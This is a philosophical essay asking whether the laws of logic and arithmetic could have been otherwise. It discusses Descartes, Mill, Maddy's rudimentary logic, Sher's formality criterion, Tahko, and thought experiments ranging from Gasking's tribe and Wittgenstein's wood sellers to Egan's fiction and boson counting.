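René Descartes thought that God freely created the "eternal truths", including those of arithmetic and geometry. In a letter to Denis Mesland in May 1644, he wrote that God did not have to make it true that contradictories cannot be true together, and "could have done the opposite". He was more guarded with Antoine Arnauld in 1648. He would not dare to say that God cannot make one and two add up to something other than three, and said only that God gave him a mind that cannot conceive of it.

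This sounds like the claim that logic is contingent, but Descartes also wrote that God willed the angles of a triangle to equal two right angles *necessarily*, so that it cannot be otherwise. The philosopher Adrian Moore treats the two letters as lapses. Patterson (2022), in *Descartes on Modality and the Eternal Truths*, thinks they can be reconciled with Descartes's other writings. On this reading, "could have done the opposite" means that no truth already in God's mind settled what he would will. God also created what is possible, so he did not choose from a list of possibilities, and he created no alternatives to the eternal truths. The law of non-contradiction would then depend on God without being contingent.

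The same distinction applies to theories that do not mention God. If logic is true because of what the world is like, it could have been false only if the world could have been different in the relevant way.

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), took the law of non-contradiction to be a generalisation from experience. He agreed that "not-p" means only that p is false, but thought we still have to learn from observation that no statement is both true and false. We notice, he argued, that belief and disbelief exclude each other in our own minds, and that darkness is absent where there is light. He did not accept our inability to conceive of an exception as proof of the law, since people once found it incredible that anyone could live on the far side of the earth without falling off.

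*What Makes Logical Truths True?* (Brîncuş, 2016) objects that we do not treat logic as a hypothesis. Suppose we accept "A" and "if A then B", infer B, and then discover that B is false. We would conclude that one of the premises was wrong or that we had made a mistake about B, not that the inference was invalid. Mill could answer that a rule with such a long record of success should be the last thing we blame, but he does not identify any feature of our universe that explains the record.

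### Maddy's structure of objects and properties

Penelope Maddy identifies such a feature in *Second Philosophy* (2007) and *The Logical Must* (2014). Her imagined inquirer, the Second Philosopher, begins with ordinary perception, improves on it with experiments and theories, and answers philosophical questions by the same methods. In a review of *The Logical Must*, Gustafsson (2015) remarks that Maddy even tries to fit Wittgenstein's views on logic to this naturalist approach.

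Maddy starts from Immanuel Kant, who combined two attractive ideas: that logic reflects the general structure of the world, and that it is built into our thinking. Kant could hold both because he thought that our minds impose this structure on the world as we experience it. Maddy thinks that parts of the world have the structure whether or not anyone is thinking about them, and that our minds evolved to detect it. She calls it KF-structure, after Kant and Gottlob Frege, whose logic added to Kant's account. It has four parts:

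- There are objects.
- The objects have properties and stand in relations.
- These situations form compounds with "and", "or" and "not".
- Some situations depend on others, so that if the first obtains, the second does too.

An apple on a table is an object with a colour and a position. It may be red or green, and if someone pulls the table away, it will fall. Some inferences are reliable where the world has this structure. For example, if the apple is red or green, and it is not green, then it is red. Logicians call this inference disjunctive syllogism.

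### What survives in rudimentary logic

Maddy calls the logic that holds wherever there is KF-structure *rudimentary logic*. It is much weaker than classical logic. In *Logical Realism*, Sher compares the theory with her own and lists modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q) and disjunctive syllogism among the rules that still hold. Modus tollens (from "if p then q" and not-q, infer not-p) and reductio ad absurdum fail.

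The failures come from two features of the structure. Properties can have borderline cases, so a statement may be neither true nor false. And "if" expresses a real dependency, whereas the classical "if p then q" means only that p is false or q is true.

Suppose that if a pond is frozen, it will bear a dog's weight. If the pond is frozen, we can infer by modus ponens that it will bear the dog. Now suppose that the dog falls in. It cannot be true that the pond was frozen, but it may not have been false either, since the surface may have been half ice and half slush. The dependency covers only the case where the pond is frozen, not borderline cases, so we cannot infer that the pond was not frozen. Reductio fails for a similar reason, because an assumption that leads to a contradiction is not true but may be indeterminate instead of false.

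Excluded middle also fails for the slushy pond. The law of non-contradiction holds in only one of its two senses. As in strong Kleene logic, the formula "not-(p and not-p)" is indeterminate when p is, but no contradiction is ever true. So Maddy's structure rules out the case Aristotle forbade, an object that both has and lacks a property.

Disjunctive syllogism holds in the structure Maddy describes only because she takes having a property and lacking it to exclude each other. One could imagine a world of objects and properties in which an object can both have and lack the same property. The law would fail there, and Priest's logic LP would describe that world better than rudimentary logic. The existence of objects and properties therefore does not by itself explain why the law holds.

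### The evidence from physics and from infants

Maddy's evidence that the structure exists comes partly from physics. We recognise by common sense that there are apples, chairs and boulders, which have edges, hold together and move as units. Scientists have confirmed and explained this. The atoms in an apple differ from those in the air around it, bonds between the apple's atoms keep it in one piece, and electromagnetic forces make it solid. Scientists have also found many objects that people did not know about through common sense, such as blood cells and spider mites.

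The rest of the evidence comes from psychology. Four-month-old infants already divide what they see into objects, using cues such as whether the parts touch, move together and follow continuous paths. Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke (1983) showed infants of this age a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. When the infants lost interest, the researchers showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had taken the visible ends to be parts of one rod.

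Infants pay less attention to other cues, such as similarity, which are less reliable guides to what belongs together. Maddy concludes that we see the world as made of objects because, at the scale we live on, it is made of objects. Chicks, pigeons and monkeys seem to respond to the same features as infants do.

Brîncuş doubts that psychology can tell us this, because observers always approach the world with human expectations, and the structure they observe may not be the real one. But Maddy does not rely only on psychology, and physics has corrected some of our expectations. If scientists could find only the structure they expected, they would not have discovered that it breaks down at small scales.

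A more limited worry is that the rod experiment is only about objects. Logic also requires that nothing both has and lacks the same property, and Maddy needs separate evidence for this.

### Why Maddy thinks the structure is contingent

Maddy holds that our world's KF-structure is a contingent physical fact. She explains why rudimentary logic seems necessary much as David Hume explained why the laws of nature do, but she appeals to cognitive mechanisms we have from infancy rather than to habit. These mechanisms make simple inferences seem obvious, and we then build those inferences into our idea of a possible world.

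This explains why we would think logic necessary even if it were not. But we would think the same if it were necessary, since evolution would presumably have fitted our minds to a necessary structure just as well as to a contingent one. So the psychological explanation removes one reason to believe that logic is necessary, but gives no reason to believe that it is contingent.

Maddy's better argument is that part of the actual world lacks KF-structure. At very small scales, things do not travel along continuous paths as baseballs do, and Maddy thinks that physics even undermines the idea that they are individual things. If she is right, we do not have to imagine a world without KF-structure and wonder whether it is possible, because whatever is actual is possible.

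The argument depends on how we interpret quantum mechanics. It also generalizes from part of the world to the whole. Even if electrons are not individual objects, it does not follow that there could have been a universe with no objects at all.

### From rudimentary to classical logic

Classical logic is more powerful and easier to use than rudimentary logic, and Maddy thinks logicians reach it by idealising. They pretend that every name refers to something and that every predicate has a sharp boundary. They replace real dependencies with the classical "if", and they allow formulas of any length. Physicists do something similar when they ignore friction. Such idealisations are justified if they give us results we could not otherwise get and do not distort anything that matters. Where they do distort something, we can use a non-classical logic instead.

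If Maddy is right, classical logic is not strictly true even of ordinary objects such as ponds and apples. The law of excluded middle would then be a useful simplification in our universe, and we would have no reason to expect it to be more than that in others.

Her account also divides arithmetic. KF-structure is enough for 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6, since these describe what happens when we put small collections of objects together. But it is not enough for reasoning about all the numbers at once, as mathematicians do when they write "0, 1, 2, ...". Maddy assigns this part of arithmetic to higher mathematics, which in her view does not describe the physical world in the same way.

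Sher points out that Maddy's account may not separate logic from other reliable inferences. "This is a dog, so it barks" might rest on the same kind of physical and psychological facts as "This dog barks, so it barks or meows." Maddy does not mind this, because she is not trying to define logic. But most people who ask whether logic is universal think the second inference is safe in a way the first is not, and her theory does not explain the difference.

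### Sher's argument from formality

Gila Sher also thinks that logic depends on the world, but she starts from the purpose of logic, which is to take us from truths to further truths in every subject. Suppose a new logic permits an inference from certain premises to S. If those premises are true and S is false, we should reject the logic, however elegant it is. We should also reject it if S is true whenever the premises are, but only by accident.

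Sher therefore looks for properties whose laws do not depend on which things happen to exist. Every property is unaffected by some differences between things. Being human, for example, applies to men and women alike, but not to dogs. Some properties are unaffected by any difference between individuals, and Sher calls these *formal*.

To define this precisely, let D be any collection of individuals, called a domain, and let B be the members of D that have some property. Let D′ and B′ be another such pair. An isomorphism between the pairs matches the members of D one to one with the members of D′, with none left over, so that the members of B are matched with exactly the members of B′. A property of these pairs is invariant under isomorphism if, whenever it applies to one pair, it applies to every isomorphic pair. Sher counts a property as formal if it is invariant under all isomorphisms, including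 those involving domains of merely possible individuals.

For example, let D be three cats, two of them black, and let D′ be three planets, two of them with rings. We can match the black cats with the ringed planets and the remaining cat with the remaining planet. "B has at least one member" and "B has exactly two members" are true of both pairs, but "B contains a cat" is true only of the first. The first two properties are formal and the third is not.

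Sher uses this to explain why the following inference is valid:

1. Something is P or Q. (The collection of things that are P or Q has a member.)
2. Nothing is P. (The collection of things that are P is empty.)
3. So something is Q. (The collection of things that are Q has a member.)

The inference rests on the law that if two collections together have a member and one of them is empty, the other has a member. This law involves only formal properties, which do not depend on whether individuals are cats or planets, actual or merely possible. It therefore cannot hold for some individuals and fail for others. It applies even to physically impossible individuals, and Sher concludes that it is necessary in a stronger sense than any law of physics.

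Sher treats arithmetic in the same way. "If there are exactly two Ps and exactly two Qs, and nothing is both, then exactly four things are P or Q" also mentions only formal properties. Unlike Maddy, she does not separate simple sums from higher mathematics. For her, mathematics studies the laws of formal properties, and logic uses those laws in reasoning.

### Whether invariance assumes classical logic

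To prove the law behind Sher's example, we choose a member d of the combined collection. Then d is P or d is Q. Since nothing is P, d is not P. Therefore d is Q. The last step is disjunctive syllogism, a rule that dialetheists reject.

The inference fails in a domain that contains only the box in Priest's story, which is both empty and not empty. Here P is "empty" and Q is "made of steel". "Something is empty or made of steel" is true, because the box is empty. "Nothing is empty" is also true, because the only thing in the domain is not empty. But "Something is made of steel" is simply false, because the box is made of cardboard.

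Sher's definition excludes this domain because it uses ordinary set theory, in which an individual is never both in a collection and not in it. Invariance alone would not exclude it. We could assign each property two collections, the things that have it and the things that lack it, and let them overlap. If we then require isomorphisms to preserve both collections, the "or", "not" and "something" of LP are invariant too. A dialetheist could therefore accept Sher's criterion and conclude that the laws of LP are the formal ones.

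Brîncuş reports a related objection from Marcus Rossberg. Classical mathematics supports classical logic, but intuitionist mathematics, which does without excluded middle, supports intuitionist logic just as well. If both logics describe the structure of reality, it is hard to see how they can disagree. Rossberg suggests that mathematics may impose a structure on reality instead of discovering one.

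Sher accepts some circularity. Like Bueno and Colyvan, she would hold one principle fixed while testing another, then swap their roles. This is a reasonable way to look for mistakes, but it gives classical logic no advantage if a dialetheist can use the same process and arrive at LP.

Sher also claims less than her word "necessary" suggests. She leaves open whether the formal laws could have been different, and whether properties divide a domain into two parts or three. In a footnote she imagines different "formal multiverses", each with its own formal laws that hold more widely than its physical laws. Her view therefore contradicts Maddy's less directly than it first seems. Maddy says that the world could have lacked the structure behind logic, while Sher says that the formal laws, whatever they are, hold across a wider range of possibilities than physical laws do. Her argument does not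 show that this range includes every universe that could have existed.

### Tahko's defence of the law as a metaphysical principle

Tahko (2009), in *The Law of Non-Contradiction as a Metaphysical Principle*, takes the law to be about things and says we can state it without "not". Some properties exclude others. Nothing can be both red and green all over, and a particle cannot both have and lack an electric charge. The Liar sentence does not threaten this principle, because it shows at most that our language contains contradictions.

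Tahko uses Edwin Mares's distinction between two kinds of dialetheism. Semantic dialetheists think that anything we can describe with a true contradiction can be described just as accurately without one. Metaphysical dialetheists think that some part of the world, or of a possible world, cannot be described accurately without a contradiction. Tahko accepts the first view and rejects the second. For example, a pen leaving a sheet of paper may seem, at one instant, to both touch and not touch it, but the contradiction disappears if we define touching by the electrical repulsion between them.

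Tahko's positive argument is about electric charge. Atoms hold together because charged particles attract and repel each other in regular ways. He argues that if a particle could both have and lack a charge, these effects could not arise, atoms would fall apart, and there would be no large objects. A dialetheist might reply that atoms would then both hold together and not. Tahko answers that such atoms would be unstable, and large objects need stability.

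This answer assumes that something cannot both hold together and fail to hold together, which the dialetheist denies. The argument also has the same gap as several of Aristotle's. It may show that matter would be impossible if all charges were contradictory, but one contradictory particle in a distant galaxy would not make every apple fall apart. Finally, the argument is about our universe. Tahko allows that charges might have had different powers, so the argument shows little about a universe without charges or stable matter.

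Motion is a harder case for Tahko. At any single instant, a flying arrow is in just one place and makes no progress, so it is puzzling that it moves. Priest concludes that motion is contradictory. Tahko lists several alternatives. Perhaps time does not consist of instants, or perhaps to move is just to be in different places at different times. Or perhaps a moving arrow has a tendency at each instant to go in a certain direction, which an arrow at rest lacks. Tahko thinks this last theory changes our picture of reality less than Priest's does. He adds that the choice is partly empirical, in which case experience could count against the law of non-contradiction.

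### What in the world corresponds to "not"

According to Priest, the world itself could contain a contradiction only if reality consisted of facts, and each possible fact that made a statement true had an opposite that made its negation true. A contradiction would exist if both facts did. JC Beall compares these positive and negative facts to positive and negative charges, since we postulate both facts and charges to explain something. Tahko replies that we can detect charges by experiment, whereas nothing we observe requires negative facts.

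Zangwill, in *Logic as Metaphysics*, defends the view that "and", "or" and "not" refer to features of the world. Gómez and Rubenstein (2026), in *Logical Atomism*, describe the opposite view, that fundamental reality is logically simple. On this view, there may be a basic fact that a particular electron is negatively charged, but there is no further basic fact that it is negatively *or* positively charged.

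If logical atomism is true, none of the basic facts are negative, so they could not contradict each other in Priest's sense, which requires a fact and its opposite. The law of non-contradiction would not explain this, because it would apply only when we described the basic facts in sentences containing "not". Maddy could accept this, since an apple's being red is enough to make it true that it is red or green. Tahko would find it harder to accept, because he wants the law itself to be a fundamental principle about reality.

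Brîncuş also raises two objections to Tahko's later definition of a logical truth as one that holds in every *genuinely possible* configuration of the world. The definition is circular if we identify these configurations by checking whether they obey logic. If we identify them some other way, Tahko needs to explain how we know which ones they are.

The other objection is that nobody could test the law of non-contradiction. A coin looks circular from the front but not from the side, so we say that these are different respects. Seen from the front, it fills an angle of thirty degrees at one distance and sixty at another, so we count a difference in distance as a difference in respect too. Brîncuş thinks that we use the law to decide what counts as the same respect, and so protect it from every counterexample. That claim is too strong for the coin example, because we can measure our distance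 from the coin without first thinking about contradictions.

Tahko's fallback position is that if quantum mechanics turns out to involve real contradictions, the law of non-contradiction would still hold for large objects, even if their consistency somehow arose from inconsistent parts. The law would then hold at one level of reality but not another, which is close to Maddy's view of logic as a whole.

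### Reasoning about a world without the structure

If KF-structure is contingent, a world could lack it, and we can ask which logic we should use to reason about that world. Suppose it contains only a featureless fog. We might say that the fog is cold and infer that it is not hot, but then we have treated it as an object with a property. If we say instead that the temperature varies from place to place, we have treated the places as objects. It is difficult to describe anything without reintroducing KF-structure.

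Using classical logic to describe a world does not prove that the world has the structure that makes classical logic reliable, because our descriptions can have features that the things they describe lack. Engineers use equations for a continuous fluid to predict the flow of water, although water consists of separate molecules. Similarly, physicists reason classically about mathematical models of electrons, and Maddy can say that the models have KF-structure while the electrons do not.

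The claim that we cannot reason without logic does not help either. Leech (2015), in *Logic and the Laws of Thought*, defends the view that some logical principles are immune to rational doubt, and considers the idea that someone who follows no valid rule is not making an inference at all. This may be true of everyone who reasons, including anyone reasoning about the fog, but the fog itself does not reason and so does not need to meet the conditions for reasoning.

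Maddy's claim that logic is contingent has a different problem. A world without objects and properties would contain no object that both has and lacks a property, so by our usual standards "No object both has and lacks a property" would be true there, just as "No unicorn both has and lacks a horn" is true in a world without unicorns. Logic would be useless in such a world, but following its rules would not lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

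To show that the law of non-contradiction is contingent in the sense that matters here, Maddy would need a world that we can describe with some true statements, at least some of which also have true negations. For the other rules, she would need a world in which a classically valid argument has true premises and a conclusion that is not true. The indeterminate pond, an ordinary case of slush, is such a counterexample to modus tollens if we read "if" as a real dependency. The absence of objects does not provide a counterexample to disjunctive syllogism or the law of non-contradiction.

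## Counting and reasoning under alien physics

A universe with no objects would contain nothing to count, but this would not make any sum false. Philosophers, mathematicians and one novelist have imagined stranger cases, in which things multiply or merge when we count them, or creatures calculate by rules that contradict ours. Such a case might change which sums are true, or it might change only which sums are useful or what the creatures believe.

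### Drops that merge and objects that appear

When two raindrops merge on a window, one drop and one drop make one drop. Someone might say that in a universe where everything behaved like this, one and one would make one.

A sum is about how many things there are, not what happens when we push them together. Suppose a window has exactly one drop of water on the left, exactly one on the right, and no others. Then there are exactly two drops on the window. If they merge, there is one drop afterwards, but at no time is there one on the left, one on the right and only one in total.

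*Arithmetic and Reality*, a development of Karl Popper's ideas, starts from Stephan Körner's distinction between "1 + 1 = 2" and "one apple and one apple makes two apples". The second sentence includes the claim that apples stay separate when we put them together. Raindrops, by contrast, merge. Creatures in a universe where objects merge this way might have little use for our addition in predicting how many things they will find, and might prefer an operation on which one and one give one. That operation is consistent, and we can describe it in our own mathematics. They would still want ordinary addition for weights, since a merged drop weighs as much as the two that formed it.

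The online essay *What are you counting?* makes a similar point about sheep. It argues that two sheep take more than twice as much information to describe as one, because we also have to describe how they are related. The example is doubtful, since we could describe the second sheep briefly by listing how it differs from the first. But either way, doubling the number of sheep does not simply double the information needed to describe them.

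John Stuart Mill discussed the opposite case, which he took from an anonymous barrister. In this imagined world, a fifth thing appears whenever anyone puts two pairs of things together, or even thinks of them together. Mill thought people there would find it natural that two and two make five, but only if the experience was immediate, familiar from early life and "free from even the semblance of an exception" (quoted in *The Fourth Way*).

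Those people would correctly predict how many things they would find, but anyone who watched closely enough would see four things and then a fifth arriving. If the fifth arrived too fast for anyone to notice, they would have a false belief about addition that never led them to a wrong prediction. In 1884, Gottlob Frege mocked Mill's idea that sums report what happens when we rearrange objects. He wrote that if Mill were right, we would be lucky that not everything is nailed down, because otherwise 2 + 1 would not be 3.

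### A jellyfish with nothing to count

In a 1995 book review, the mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined that intelligence had developed in a vast, solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific instead of in humans. The jellyfish feels the motion, temperature and pressure of the water around it and never meets a separate object. Atiyah thought it would have nothing to count and so would never arrive at the whole numbers. He was arguing against the view that mathematicians discover numbers that exist independently of us.

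The jellyfish might still discover whole numbers, since it could notice its own pulses, one after another. Whole numbers also turn up in the study of continuous things. A standing wave in a ring-shaped channel has to fit a whole number of wavelengths into the ring, and a current can circle a rock once or twice but cannot return to its starting point after one and a half turns. A jellyfish that understood waves well enough might discover whole numbers this way.

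Even if Atiyah's jellyfish never learned to count, two fish and two other fish swimming beyond its reach would still be four fish. His example concerns what a creature would think of and find useful, and it is quite persuasive about that. Our mathematics probably reflects our life among solid objects, and there may be mathematics we have never thought of that would seem elementary to a jellyfish, but it would not contradict ours.

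### Gasking's multiplication table

The philosopher Douglas Gasking went further in "Mathematics and the World" (1940), arguing that people could use almost any multiplication table and still build houses successfully if they changed how they measured or counted to compensate.

Suppose a tribe marks its measuring rods so that a length of *n* yards reads 2*n* − 2.

| Length in our yards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
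|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on the tribe's rod | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

A tiler in the tribe has to cover a floor that we would call 3 yards by 5, using tiles one yard square. The rod reads 4 and 8. In the tribe's multiplication table 4 × 8 = 15, so the tiler buys 15 tiles, and they cover the floor exactly. For a floor that we would call 4 yards square, the rod reads 6 and 6, and in the table 6 × 6 = 16. The rule behind the table is

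*a* × *b* = (*a* + 2)(*b* + 2) / 4,

because a reading of *a* means a length of (*a* + 2)/2 yards. The smallest floor looks oddest. It measures 0 by 0, and 0 × 0 = 1.

Gasking concluded that our multiplication table does not describe the world and that we keep it because it is convenient. He thought the tribe's table would work too.

The tribe runs into difficulties when it does anything else with its numbers. Fences of 3 and 5 yards, placed end to end, reach 8 yards. The rod measures these three lengths as 4, 8 and 14, so the tribe needs a rule for adding lengths on which 4 + 8 = 14. But combining 4 tiles with 8 tiles gives 12 tiles, if the tribe counts tiles as we do. It therefore needs either two kinds of addition or a strange way of counting as well.

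Hector-Neri Castañeda's reply, in a 1959 paper, is based on counting. Wilson (2000), in *Could Experience Disconfirm the Propositions of Arithmetic?*, applies Castañeda's principles to apples on a table. We point at each apple once, give it the next number, starting from 1, and take the last number as the number of apples. Anyone who counts this way can lay out four rows of eight tiles and get 32. So if the tribe counts as we do, its "4 × 8 = 15" cannot be about four rows of eight, and if it counts differently, its numerals do not mean what ours mean.

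We can translate everything the tribe says about floors. When the tiler says "4 × 8 = 15", we would say that (4 + 2)(8 + 2)/4 = 15, which was true before anybody marked a rod. Sider, in *Classical Conventionalism*, gives Quine's general principle that definitions turn truths into other truths and do not create any. Gasking could answer that the tribe can translate our table into theirs just as well. That is true, but it means the two peoples agree about every floor, so the tribe has a less convenient notation for our arithmetic rather than a rival arithmetic.

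### Selling wood by area

Ludwig Wittgenstein's wood sellers differ from us in what they do as well as in what they write. His *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* describes people who stack timber in piles of various heights and charge for the area of ground each pile covers. They justify this by saying that if you buy more wood, you must pay more. We might try to correct them by spreading out the logs of a tall, cheap pile, but perhaps they would reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. Wittgenstein comments that we would presumably say they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood".

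Barry Stroud, in "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965), asked what else these people would have to believe. A plank one inch thick and six inches wide covers six times as much ground lying flat as it does standing on its edge. Do they think it gains wood when it falls over? If a builder who runs short tries to get more wood by rearranging what he has, he will never finish his houses, and it is hard to see how there could be a timber trade. If he doesn't try this, then he has our idea of how much wood there is, and by "more wood" he means a larger area. Stroud thought that Wittgenstein's examples seem intelligible because we consider them in isolation. As we fill in the rest of these people's lives, we become less able to understand what they are supposed to be thinking.

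Stroud took the examples to show that our ways of counting, measuring and inferring are a contingent fact about us. Creatures might have reacted differently to the same training, and nothing in the training could have forced them to react as we do. But he denied that this gives us an intelligible alternative in which different answers are correct. Michael Dummett had taken Wittgenstein to claim that we choose our arithmetic. Stroud denied that we do, on the grounds that we do not have a range of options that we understand.

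In *Mathematical Relativism*, Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2006) similarly ask in what sense the unfamiliar mathematics of real cultures conflicts with ours. The wood sellers, who charge by area, disagree with us about how to run a business, but their prices do not conflict with our mathematics.

### Frege's madmen

In the introduction to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege attacked logicians who thought that the laws of logic describe how human minds work and might therefore be different for other beings. He imagined meeting beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours and often led them to opposite results in practice. His opponents could only note that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for us. Frege would call such thinking "a hitherto unknown type of madness". He distinguished laws about what beings *take* to be true from laws about what *is* true, and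 he wanted to know which side was right.

"Which side is right?" is a good question to ask about most laws of logic, but it works less well for the law of non-contradiction because it assumes that the two sides are not both right. Frege could not prove this to beings who reject the law, and like Aristotle, he accepted that the most basic laws have no proof. He still thought that we cannot suppose such beings to be correct, though we can easily suppose that they exist.

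The neuroscientist Eric Thomson, in *Logic as contingent*, suggests that people kept the rules of inference that worked and dropped those that did not. One of his examples of a bad rule is inferring A from "if A then B" and B. If it has rained, the ground is wet, but wet ground does not prove that it has rained, because someone may have emptied a bucket. On a planet where only rain ever wet the ground, this use of the rule would never mislead anyone, and the inhabitants might come to find it obvious. The rule would still be invalid, because a visitor could wet the ground with a bucket, and the inhabitants would then wrongly infer that it had rained. So different physics can lead creatures to trust different rules without making those rules valid.

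Daniele Garancini argues that human genes limit what we can understand, and that these limits are our best guide to the boundaries of logic. But what we can conceive may not match what is possible, just as we can conceive of gold having a different atomic number even though it could not.

### What would change a belief and what would change the sum

In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues that a fact can be unconditional even if nobody's belief in it is. He says he cannot conceive of a situation in which 2 + 2 = 4 is false, but can easily imagine one that would convince him that 2 + 2 = 3. He gets up one morning, puts two earplugs down next to two others, and sees three, though none has appeared or vanished. He gets three again when he pictures the operation in his head, and a calculator and other people agree. He would then conclude that his memory of 2 +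 2 = 4 was wrong, perhaps because his brain was damaged or somebody had tampered with it. The same kind of evidence convinces him now that the answer is four.

In a comment headed *This sentence of Eliezer's is where the action is*, a reader objects that no situation could convince Yudkowsky that two and two make three, because anyone who says something unconventional about whole numbers is no longer talking about them. This seems too strict, since a child who says that seven eights are fifty-four is talking about whole numbers and has made a mistake. But the objection does expose something odd in the story. Yudkowsky's mental picture of the earplugs changes along with the earplugs, so we seem to be imagining someone whose ability to count has broken down rather than someone who has learned something by looking at them.

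In *Math is Subjunctively Objective* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines neutrinos striking his brain so that he pictures two dots and three dots and gets six. He argues that he would then say 2 + 3 = 6, but 2 + 3 would still be 5, because "you can’t change arithmetic by tampering with a calculator". An imaginary critic replies that he only thinks so because he is imagining the case with his present brain, which gives the answer five. The critic adds that after the neutrinos, he would insist just as firmly that 2 + 3 is 6 whatever anyone thinks.

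Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that it matters. He also uses his brain to form beliefs about gravity, but changing those beliefs would not let him fly. A question he answers with his brain need not be about his brain. He notes that sheep, rocks and calculators all give matching results, as if they had something in common, and takes this as evidence of a fact outside his brain. When the critic asks where this fact is, Yudkowsky admits that he has no idea.

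The essays are right to keep the two questions apart. But the agreement of sheep, rocks and calculators is evidence from our universe only.

### Greg Egan's two arithmetics

In Greg Egan's story "Luminous" (1995), physical computation can change arithmetic. Two mathematicians find a long chain of reasoning that leads from a statement about whole numbers to its negation. They explain this by proposing that no arithmetical statement was true or false until some physical process tested it. In the early universe, particles in different places settled different statements independently, and the results did not all fit together. Two incompatible arithmetics have survived, and the border between them runs through statements about enormous numbers. People can move the border by computing results near it. In the sequel, "Dark Integers" (2007), the other side's inhabitants, whose physics depends on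 their arithmetic, retaliate when someone on our side disturbs it.

Part of this is coherent, since there could be a universe in which every computer, however carefully built, gave an unexpected answer to certain very long additions. That would be a law of physics, and engineers would have to allow for it.

It is much harder to see how the sum itself could change. Addition obeys two rules: *x* + 0 = *x*, and *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1. Let *a* and *b* be two huge numbers with the sum *c*, and suppose that on the far side *a* + *b* is *c* + 1. Starting there from *a* + 0 = *a*, we can increase the second number by one at a time until it reaches *b*. If every step raised the total by exactly one, the last total would be *c*. So at some step the total does not go up by one, and the second rule fails. The far side therefore has a different operation, as Gasking's tribe does, which matches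 addition only for small numbers. Similarly, if the far side uses non-standard numbers, they are different objects from our numbers, and facts about them don't change the facts about ours.

One could defend Egan's premise by denying that the untested steps have any truth value. Nobody has carried out all the steps up to *b*, so perhaps nothing settles what they would give. This defence gives up excluded middle for very large numbers, which some philosophers of mathematics would accept. But it also gives up the second rule as a general truth, because if the rule is true for every *x* and *y*, it settles *a* + *b* in advance. A second problem is that a cluster of particles can test a sum only if it is adding, and we can call what it does adding only if there is a difference between adding correctly and going wrong. If whatever the particles did became the right answer, there would be no such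 difference.

The remaining option is that *a* + *b* both is and is not *c*, which would be a true contradiction. The people in the story do reason as if explosion failed, since they find a contradiction in arithmetic and do not conclude that everything is true. On this reading, the story is no less coherent than Priest's box and is open to the same doubts.

### Two coins and two bosons

Real physics has already produced one strange count. Two tossed coins have four possible arrangements: both heads, both tails, heads on the first and tails on the second, and the reverse. There are four even if nobody can tell the coins apart. Fair coins land with one head and one tail half the time, because two of the four arrangements give that result.

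Now take two identical bosons, such as two photons, the particles of light. Suppose each can be in state *A* or state *B*. There are only three arrangements: both in *A*, both in *B*, and one in each. When these are equally likely, we find one particle in each state a third of the time rather than half. Satyendra Nath Bose used this way of counting in 1924 to derive the observed spectrum of heat radiation.

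Two times two is still four, and the mistake was in what we multiplied. We get four arrangements by giving each of the two particles two options, which assumes that "the first in *A* and the second in *B*" differs from "the second in *A* and the first in *B*". For bosons, these are the same arrangement, so there are only three.

Bosons are like money in a bank in this respect. If I have two pounds in two accounts, the balances can be two and none, one and one, or none and two. It makes no sense to ask *which* pound is in the first account. In each case the balances add up to two, just as the numbers of bosons in *A* and *B* do. So there can be a definite number of bosons without their being individuals we could label and follow. Physicists use ordinary addition to count both the particles and the arrangements.

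This result supports Maddy's claim that the smallest things may not be individual objects, but does not prove it. We can also keep the labels and write down the four combinations. The mathematics then allows three independent states that stay the same when we swap the labels and one that changes sign, and bosons are never in the fourth. On that view the particles may be individuals, with a law of nature ruling out one of their states, and 3 + 1 = 4 holds on either view.

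### Whether arithmetic is immune too cheaply

The raindrops and the bosons suggest a general reply to anyone who thinks experience could refute a sum. We never test arithmetic by itself. One reader of Yudkowsky's second essay points out that applying 2 + 3 = 5 to rocks requires the additional claim that combining rocks works like adding numbers. If the prediction fails, we can blame that claim. For example, if a rocket leaves the Earth at half the speed of light and fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to itself, the probe recedes from the Earth at 0.8 times the speed of light. Physicists rejected the assumption that speeds combine by addition and kept the sum 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

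The trouble with this reply is that we could give it whatever we observed. Wright (2025), in *Reflections on Wittgenstein on the Normativity of Arithmetic*, imagines a bowl of fruit. We carefully count seven bananas, five apples and nothing else, then count all the fruit and get thirteen. The result is the same every time we repeat this, and nobody can find a miscount or see any fruit arrive or leave. Wright thinks that we would still blame the counting or the fruit, or suspect that we were going mad, and would never consider that arithmetic might be unreliable for this bowl. That leaves the question of what justifies our certainty.

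Defenders of Euclid's geometry could once say the same. Around 1900, Henri Poincaré argued that if starlight seemed to break Euclid's rules, astronomers could always say that light does not travel in straight lines, and that they would find this more convenient than giving up Euclid. After Einstein, physicists decided instead that space is not Euclidean. Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms, so in a sense his geometry was never refuted, but people were wrong to believe that it described space. If arithmetic is immune only in this sense, its immunity is worth very little, because we could keep "7 + 5 = 12" as a theorem even in a universe where adding 5 pieces of fruit to a bowl of 7 never gave 12.

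*Mathematical Necessity and Reality* (1989) rejects Einstein's claim that mathematics is certain only where it does not refer to reality, and offers examples that seem to be both necessary and about reality. Einstein's view is hard to apply to simple sums, because they have no pure meaning separate from their everyday one. Wright points out that the number 7 in number theory is the same 7 that a child learns by counting on her fingers, so we don't need a theory of the things being counted to connect the two.

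So the general reply isn't enough to explain Wright's fruit example. It works for raindrops and speeds, where the extra claim is about what happens when we combine things. But the bananas and apples were in the bowl all along, and we only counted them in two ways, without combining anything.

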